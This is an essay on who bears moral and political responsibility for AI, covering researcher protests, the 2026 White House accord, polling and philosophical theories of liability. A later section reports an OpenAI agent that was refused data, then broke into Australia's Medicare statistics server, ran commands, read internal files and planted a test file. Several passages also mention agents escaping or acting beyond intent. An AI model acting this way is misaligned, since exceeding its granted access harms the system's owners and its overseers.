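The critics are right that people who build credit-scoring software have as much reason to examine their work as people who fear the end of the world. But comparing AI to the bomb need not hide human responsibility, since Anders wrote about the bomb to insist on it. The summer's incidents also make HIIG's account of machines look incomplete. OpenAI deployed its agents and remains responsible for them, but unlike a bomb, they did something their makers had not intended.

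The comparison fails more clearly when it comes to refusing work. Anders could ask workers to have nothing to do with nuclear weapons because he thought the weapons had no good use. The same AI model may help one person discover a drug and another attack a hospital's computers. A product strike by AI workers would therefore make more sense against a particular contract or training run than against the whole technology.

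### Letters and resignations

Google employees tried something like this in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which the company's software analysed drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in 2025, which supports Anders's warning that nobody can win a product strike for good. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the military's pressure to loosen restrictions on its use of their AI, although the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for resisting that pressure.

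The largest protest came on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, when employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, and the number later passed 1,300. They asked the American government to "support an international effort" (quoted by SmarterX) to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors.

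By Young's standard, the signatories took up political responsibility because they acted publicly and together. But they did not strike or ask their employers to stop anything. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. A signature should count for less from an executive, who can also slow down his own company, than from a junior researcher, who can do little more than ask for a collective solution. The executive may reply that slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead, but that is the lesser-evil argument again, and it needs the same support.

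Coxon resigned in September. In a post on 8 September he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns some in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

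Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do about the danger. That is a fair point about the general public, but Coxon did ask other researchers to consider whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He combined refusal with a public appeal, which the Germans Arendt admired for refusing could not have made safely.

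Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of what he wrote but stayed in their jobs. This may be consistent, since both work on safety and people inside a company can see things that outsiders can't. But they too support the company in Arendt's sense, because its safety research helps it recruit staff and win customers. They therefore need the kind of reason that applied to the safety researcher.

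Speaking up from inside can work, as Wiblin argues, because companies fear that their staff will decide they are on the wrong side and leave. It may also be risky. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers at once. According to Wiblin, they say the company gave each of them a different, weak reason, while OpenAI later spoke of a larger breach of trust that it would not specify. Huxiu reports that companies may also make departing staff promise not to disparage them if they want to keep shares they have already earned. Giving up a fortune to speak freely is admirable, and an employee who keeps quiet to hold on to one has a weaker excuse than a German who kept quiet under the Nazis to stay alive.

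Researchers who act together have less reason to fear dismissal, and a better chance of stopping a project than Rotblat had when he left the bomb project by himself. Few people know how to train the largest models, and they are hard to replace, so a few hundred of them could probably delay a training run by refusing to work on it until outsiders had checked its safeguards. There were enough July signatories to do this, but they petitioned the government instead.

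## What follows for citizens of countries that build AI

The researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the American government, which answers to millions of voters who have nothing to do with AI companies. Germans after 1945 had to ask what they owed for things their own state had done. An American who wonders what she owes for AI must also ask whether it is built in her name, because private companies build the most capable models. Any conclusion about her drawn from Jaspers, Arendt, Young and Stilz is again an inference from their arguments, but Buddeberg has written directly about shared responsibility for AI.

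### What the state does, permits and leaves alone

Some uses of AI are plainly acts of the state, and if citizens answer for their state at all, they answer for these. If the American military lets an AI system choose a target and the bomb kills a family, the United States killed them, whoever wrote the software. The same goes for AI work that the government organises or supports. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) mentions an order easing federal permits for data centres, the buildings where companies train and run their models.

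A new model from OpenAI or Google is different because the people who decided to train it don't hold public office. The state permits the training, much as it permits people to drive. Citizens aren't responsible for every car crash, but they share responsibility for the speed limit and its enforcement. Similarly, they share responsibility for how the state regulates AI training and whether it enforces those rules.

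Declining to regulate AI is harder to classify, because nothing seems to happen. No government regulated systems like these in 1990, and it would be silly to call that a policy, but by 2026 declining to regulate them had become one. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Some Republicans in Congress went further in 2025, trying to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

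Officials who consider a rule and reject it are making a decision on the state's behalf. An American therefore answers for her government's choice not to regulate AI companies, but not for each model they release. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the company answers for the break-in, and the state answers for never having sent an inspector.

### One page of promises and a binding law

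On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He had just ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method.

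The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints much of the accord's text. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is true, but the sentence includes no duty for the president, who also signed the accord. The signatories also acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

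By early December, most of the accord's measures were still only planned. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed that each would have its internal team and external auditor by the end of the month, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by 31 January also. The companies agreed to these deadlines, but no law requires them to meet them.

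The European Union's AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. It covers companies that offer their AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. These companies can't opt out, and the authorities can fine those that break the rules. The Act takes effect in stages and the EU has postponed some of its requirements, so it currently requires less than a reader of the original text might think.

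The Act doesn't release Europeans from political responsibility. A German answers for a law that her government and her representatives in the European Parliament approved, including its gaps and delays, while an American answers for her government's decision to rely on promises. Unlike the American, the German has an authority she can accuse of failing to enforce the rules.

### A voter who wants it slower

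Suppose a nurse in Ohio thinks AI companies are moving much too fast. She voted in the November 2026 midterm elections for a candidate who wanted stricter rules. At work she uses a chatbot to draft letters, and her pension fund owns shares in Nvidia.

Her opinion is common. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent thought so, although it also counted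 people who were not sure. The pollsters used different words and got nearly the same figure, so the phrasing probably doesn't explain the result.

However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A person can consistently want to slow AI down and stay ahead of China if she expects China to slow down too, or thinks the American lead is large enough to allow some delay.

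Comparing the nurse with a Canadian who pays for the same chatbot and an American hermit who has never used a computer makes it clearer where the theories differ.

| | Nurse in Ohio | Canadian user | American hermit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaspers | Liable for what her state does, despite her vote | Not liable for American policy | Liable; he included hermits |
| Arendt | Responsible for her government's policy | Responsible for Canada's policy | Responsible as a citizen |
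| Stilz | Must help repair damage from a good-faith mistake by her state | Owes nothing for an American mistake | Must help, like the nurse |
| Young | Responsible because she takes part, and should act publicly with others | Responsible on the same ground | Hardly responsible |

Stilz's theory suits AI policy better than it suits unjust wars, which are seldom honest mistakes. Informed people disagree about how much risk to accept from a new technology, and someone has to decide for everyone. If American officials weigh the evidence and get it wrong, the nurse has some reason to accept the bill as partly hers. If they ignore the evidence to please donors, Stilz's argument no longer applies to her, and the case for her paying would have to rest on the state's own debt to its victims.

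Young asks more of the nurse than Jaspers and Arendt do. Voting is not enough for Young, because it is private and she wanted people to take a public stand together. The nurse could get her union to demand a say in which AI systems the hospital buys. For Jaspers and Arendt, that would not change her share of political liability.

### Why a majority against the policy is still liable for it

Political liability has never depended on whether citizens agree with what their state does. Americans as a people can therefore be liable for letting AI move too fast even if two-thirds of them think it is, though this may seem unfair. If unpopularity cancelled a state's liability, victims' claims would depend on public opinion, and a government could avoid answering for harm by pointing out that its citizens had disapproved.

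The poll doesn't identify a group to excuse, either. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is developing too fast may have chosen a candidate because of petrol prices. The Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, so many voters may not have thought either candidate offered them a choice about it.

Opposition can affect blame. The nurse has argued and voted against the policy, so nobody can reasonably accuse her of wanting it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worries that self-driving lorries will take his job, and told the Associated Press that he didn't "have anything I can do to control" AI. Arendt accepted powerlessness as an excuse, and Theusch by himself is close to powerless. But being in the majority in a democracy is a kind of power, which makes the excuse weaker than it was for a German dissenter who didn't know whom he could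 trust. Investors evidently thought that votes could make a difference, because they sold AI shares after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the midterms, expecting more regulation. They may be wrong, since a Democratic bill to pause new data centres has not become law.

### A harm that may never happen

The postwar writers knew the camps had existed and argued about who had to answer for them. The worst that people fear from AI has not happened, and perhaps it never will.

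Jaspers's account of liability is the least useful here because he judged politics by its results. On that view, nobody is liable for a reckless policy that happens to turn out well, which is little help to someone who has to vote before the result is known. His account of moral guilt is more useful because he described how small evasions, none of them a crime, prepare the way for a later wrong. Changing the subject whenever AI comes up might be an evasion of this kind.

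For Arendt, a citizen is responsible for what her community has already done. The nurse therefore can't yet be responsible for a catastrophe in 2035, but she can be responsible for officials' decision in September 2026 to rely on a voluntary accord. Stilz's duty to repair also begins only once there is damage, but her view that citizens should campaign for a compensation scheme where none exists would apply beforehand.

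Young's theory of responsibility is forward-looking, but she began with injustices that people were already suffering, such as Sandy's search for a flat. The victims could describe what was happening to them, and others could trace the process that caused it. An engineered pandemic that may never break out has no victims to consult. Jonas's idea that power over something vulnerable creates a duty to protect it doesn't require a victim or a past wrong, but he never said how likely a danger has to be before this duty applies.

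Some people have already exposed others to a risk, though. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has argued that putting someone at risk harms her, even if she never finds out and nothing comes of it. Others reply that a person who lives to ninety without injury was not harmed. Either way, a government that allows a large risk without a good reason has acted badly even if no injury results, like Feinberg's lucky drunk drivers, and its citizens share responsibility for correcting it.

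Citizens also have a financial reason to care about risks that private companies take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. The other $90 billion falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the state steps in. Letting the company operate without insurance therefore puts public money at risk.

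States have sometimes agreed in advance on who will pay for damage. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for any damage on the ground caused by a spacecraft it launches, even if nobody proves fault, and the same applies to private craft launched from its territory. Under a similar rule for AI, Americans would know now what they would owe later, and they would probably take more interest in what AI companies were doing. The rule would not help if AI killed everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated. People can only do any good in that case by taking responsibility before it happens.

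### Buddeberg on sharing responsibility for AI

Buddeberg thinks the debate about AI has concentrated too much on who is liable after an accident. Responsibility also includes duties to look after something in future, and the obligation to give reasons to the people one's actions affect. She builds on this last sense, and combines Apel's co-responsibility with Young's account of structural injustice. Her argument can be put like this:

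1. Whoever acts owes reasons to the people the action affects, and they may ask for them.
2. AI now affects almost everyone, so people have to settle together what counts as a good reason for building or using it.
3. Laws provide standards for this, but the standards may themselves permit injustice, or go out of date as the technology changes.
4. So people have to keep examining the standards in public, and change them where necessary.
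5. Those who take part in an unjust process or benefit from it share this task, in proportion to their power.

Buddeberg therefore holds citizens responsible both as users and as members of the political public. Her main evidence of injustice comes from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. They describe people in East Africa and South-East Asia who label the data that AI systems learn from, often on very short contracts and for wages at or below what they need to live on. Buddeberg compares these workers to the sweatshop workers in Young's work. But AI has become very hard to avoid, while a shopper in a rich country can easily do without another cheap shirt, and fewer AI users know about the labour behind AI than shoppers know about sweatshops.

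This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that passing a law is enough. It also fits the nurse better than a theory of blame, because she has done nothing wrong by drafting letters with a chatbot, but she can ask her hospital who made it and under what conditions. The argument is less convincing when it moves from the claim that people owe reasons for their own actions to the claim that they share a task with everyone else. The nurse may owe her patients an explanation for using the chatbot without being obliged to make a career of campaigning.

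Buddeberg mentions European law as an example of what has already improved, but her introduction wrongly describes the EU's AI Liability Directive as adopted in September 2022. As her footnote says, the European Commission only proposed it then, and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to prove that someone was at fault, so Europeans have less protection than her introduction suggests.

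She doubts that shared responsibility can do much against the companies. They are richer than other multinationals and run many of the platforms on which people discuss politics, and she does not expect politicians who rely on those platforms, such as Trump, to curb the companies. Governments also tend to weaken laws against better-known supply-chain abuses when they worry about competitiveness. She still argues that the duty to oppose injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success, and that collective action at least keeps people aware of the problem.

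That may be enough to show that the duty exists, but people deciding what to do also need to know what might work. Public discussion is also a difficult remedy to rely on if the companies control it, though the American polls suggest that they control it less than Buddeberg fears. In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81 per cent of Democrats and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. The group has an interest in that result, but the independent polls point the same way. Most people already seem to think that AI should go more slowly, but they lack a way of getting the government to act. Buddeberg's more practical suggestions, such as unions that reach across borders and pressure for stricter laws and higher taxes on the companies, are therefore more promising than another debate.

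### An agent in the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, run by the government agency Services Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the breach, drawing on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian institute, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

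OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Still, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The delays afterwards are easier to assign to people than the break-in is:

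| Period | What happened | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to about 12 August | The breach went unnoticed | OpenAI and Services Australia, if either had detected it |
| About 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had a record of the breach but did not tell Australia | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | OpenAI's email reached a public inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | Australian officials |

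Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first but should have spoken up much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Somebody decided to wait those four weeks, and the unpredictability of AI had nothing to do with that decision.

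### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn would create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. The makers of a learning machine can't fully predict what it will do, and the machine itself can't be to blame. So when it does harm, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and Matthias thought society had to accept this or stop using such machines. John Danaher later described a "retribution gap", in which people will want to punish someone for the harm but no one will deserve it.

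Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, thinks Matthias required too much control for responsibility. Full and direct control makes someone responsible, but partial or indirect control can too. The people who release a self-driving car don't steer it, but they know it could kill somebody and they decide when it is ready. Khomkhunsorn also thinks some supposed responsibility gaps are cases of blameless harm, such as when a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver and nobody has done wrong.

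Both points apply to OpenAI's agent. People at the company chose to run it on the open internet without the usual safeguards, so they had indirect control. Whether they were careless depends on what they knew in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If they had good reason to expect the agent to do nothing worse than read about medical spending, the break-in may have been nobody's fault.

Khomkhunsorn lists Trystan Goetze among those who accept that the gap exists but think people can close it. In 2022 Goetze proposed that the people who design an AI system should take vicarious responsibility for the harm it does, even when they are not to blame for it. The term usually concerns what another person did, and Goetze extends it to machines. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, we expect the parent to apologise, pay for the glass and talk to the child, even if she couldn't have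 stopped it. OpenAI did something similar when it apologised to Australians in a blog post, although it had not meant the agent to break in.

As Feinberg warned, guilt cannot pass from one party to another, though liability can. An engineer who apologises for her system's hacking does not become guilty of it. Taking responsibility this way works better for a small team than for a company with thousands of staff, where it may be hard to say whose system it was.

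Even when no one is guilty of a harm, someone bears the loss, and it is the victim unless the law makes someone else liable. Australian taxpayers paid for the staff who checked the Medicare server and took the portal offline, and they will bear that cost unless OpenAI has to reimburse them. A court would have to decide whether the cost should fall on the company that ran the agent or the public that owned the server, but it wouldn't need to find an engineer guilty. The company chose to run the agent and expected to profit from what it learned. The EU has already revised its rules on defective products to cover AI, and under these rules a producer may have to pay even if it wasn't careless.

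### What Australians are owed

Australians have no vote in American elections and no seat on OpenAI's board, so they can't have authorised the experiment in Stilz's sense. In Arendt's account, citizens are more obviously answerable to their own community than to other people's. Australians are still exposed to the risk. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended.

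OpenAI owes the affected Australians reimbursement of the costs, prompt notice and an honest account of what happened. On Buddeberg's view, people affected by an action may demand reasons for it wherever they live, so the parliamentary inquiry was entitled to the explanation it asked for. Australians also have claims against their own government, which took nine days to tell the prime minister. During those days the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. He may have wanted to fix the vulnerability before other hackers heard of it, but the people who used the portal also had an interest in knowing.

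It is less clear what the United States owes, because no American official took part. International law has a precedent in which the United States was the injured party. From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, crossed the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An international tribunal held Canada responsible, awarded damages and, in 1941, required controls on the smelter. It reasoned that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury in another country.

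By that standard, the United States probably owes Australia nothing for the Medicare breach, because the injury was too slight. But it would owe a lot if it did nothing despite knowing that agents kept escaping, and one of them then shut down a hospital in Sydney. The nurse in Ohio would share that debt as a taxpayer. For now, she has a smaller duty to take Australians into account when she decides what rules to vote for.

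Australia isn't relying on her. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and that three days before the announcement, Australia had joined 21 other countries in calling for global oversight of AI. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027. An Australian law could bind OpenAI's business in Australia, but it would be hard to apply to a test the company runs in California.

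### Whose decision is "humanity's"?

Many people say that humanity is building AI, or that humanity must take responsibility for it. Apel also spoke of a responsibility that all human beings share. Arendt's complaint about Germans who cried "We are all guilty" suggests that such phrases can obscure who made the decisions.

The decision-makers are easy to identify. The White House accord has seven principal signatories: a president and the leaders of six companies. They decide when to start a training run, when to release a model, and whether to ask for a law or prevent one. A woman in Nairobi who labels images for a few dollars a day also helped to build AI. It can't be right to hold humanity as a whole responsible, because that would make her as responsible as the signatories.

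Ordinary ways of talking about AI hide these people even without mentioning humanity. AI progresses because companies buy the chips, hire the researchers and set the dates, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic chose to postpone training. But pollsters for the Associated Press and NORC asked whether AI "is developing" too fast, as if it did so by itself. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque who took part in the poll, said that once the ball is rolling, "it progresses fast on its own". When Australia's prime minister said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", he made it sound like the wrongdoer, although he also criticised the company for its silence.

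The word "humanity" is appropriate when a technology might kill everyone. Everyone then has a right to object to it, as Anders said of the bomb, whether or not they have a vote in Ohio or shares in OpenAI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The woman in Nairobi presumably has a view on that too, and she is entitled to ask the seven signatories which humans they mean.
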